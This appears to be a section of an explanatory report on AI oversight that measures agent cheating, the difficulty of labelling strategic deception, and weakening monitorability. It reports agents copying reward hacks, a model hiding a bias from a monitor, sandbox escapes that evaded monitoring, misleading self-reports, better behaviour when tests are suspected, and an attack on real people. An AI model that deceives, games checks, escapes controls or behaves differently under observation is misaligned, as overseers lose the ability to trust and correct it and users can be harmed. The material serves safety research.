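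The deliberate share may not stay at 1% either, because agents that work together can copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, and counted how often the agents cheated to pass an automatic check. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

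The table's arithmetic treats each verdict as independent of the others. But if other agents can see which outputs passed, one false acceptance can raise the number of wrong outputs the overseer has to catch next.

### Why real deception is hard to label

Researchers could replace these invented rates with real ones by measuring how often overseers or detectors catch AI systems deceiving people. This requires cases of deception that researchers can label with confidence, and Smith and colleagues argue that there aren't enough of them. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as a system's systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Applying that label requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

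It is often unclear whether a model's misleading output comes from a strategy or a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained to summarize loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which influenced the decision without incurring the penalty. It may have planned this concealment, or training may just have given it a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but it's impossible to tell from the summaries alone.

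Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is trying to deceive. Chatbots are usually honest by default, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that encourage lying. A model that then makes a false statement may be trying to mislead someone, or it may have taken the prompt as an instruction to play a dishonest character. Smith and colleagues find this ambiguity in some items from the MASK benchmark.

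A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a model contradicts an answer it gave in another conversation, a researcher may record a lie even though the new prompt persuaded the model and its statement is honest.

Wrong labels can distort a detector's score. Suppose a test contains 100 cases labelled as deception, but 60 of them are role-play. A detector that flags all the role-play and only 10 of the 40 real cases would score 70%, but a developer who relied on it would miss three quarters of the real deception.

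Researchers can sometimes distinguish a strategy from a reflex by changing the circumstances. For example, they might tell the loan model that no monitor will read its summary. If it still used loaded language instead of naming the nationality, that would suggest a reflex. Such tests take careful work for each behaviour, and the researcher has to be sure that the model believed the new information.

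Smith and colleagues consider several other ways around the problem and expect each to help only somewhat. Researchers can look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intent. They can fine-tune models to deceive, collect cases of deception from ordinary use, or hope that a detector trained on simple cases will work on complex ones. They can also use a model's written reasoning to label its outputs, a method Smith and colleagues thought sound for 2025 models but perhaps not for later ones.

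The probe that detected Wen and colleagues' sleeper agent failed on errors from approval training. Smith and colleagues question whether a model that misbehaves when a trigger appears is deceiving strategically. If it isn't, neither result shows how well the probe would work on one that does deceive strategically.

### How current models stand

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI tracks monitorability in models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

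One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's sneaky prover had to work out its error in the same text that the verifier read, but a model that can plan silently would not have to.

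AISI also told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

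The 45% is a minimum for the share of attempts that the monitor missed, because it leaves out failed attempts that also went unnoticed. It also leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it was following instructions, so the test measures how well a model can evade a monitor, not how often it would try to unprompted. 凤凰网科技 adds that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

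Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks without being told to, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate.

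In the example with 1,000 outputs, these figures concern how many outputs are deliberately wrong, not how many of those an overseer would accept. Models can also cheat without deceiving anyone. AISI found cheating in all five models it studied in July 2026, at rates between 7.8% and 14.1% on cybersecurity tasks, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. The institute counted any attempt to reach the goal by breaking the rules or leaving the scope of the task, and stressed that this did not imply a humanlike intention to deceive. But the models did not always admit what they had done when researchers asked, and reading their reasoning did not reveal every case, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

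The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark, still in development. While checking Fable 5.2's runs, peralice, an experienced overseer, at first thought that the automatic graders were raising false alarms, because the model's account of its work looked innocent. On closer reading, peralice found that the account was misleading and the graders were right. The model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference was large enough to matter.

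### What suspicion of being tested does to the figures

A model's cheating rate in a test predicts its behaviour elsewhere only if it behaves the same way in both settings. 凤凰网科技 reports that Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs of one pre-release AISI test whether it was being evaluated, and that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured cheating rate will be too low, possibly by a lot. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and never cheats in those, but cheats in 25% of the rest. The measured rate would be 1% (0.04 × 0.25), but users whose tasks never looked like tests would see a rate of 25%.

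There is tentative evidence of such an effect in one model. When peralice added a line to a prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The comparison took only a couple of days and used a single environment designed to tempt models to cheat, so the size of the drop may not hold in other environments.

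But suspicion can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For instance, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning it would otherwise obey.

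Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results a lot. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective shifted the results in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned both the test and what it measured.

So a test score can't be corrected just by knowing how often the model was suspicious. Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is beginning to directly track the gap between tests and real use.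 OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less credit when the model suspects a test, because a deceptive model would also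 have reason to behave well then.
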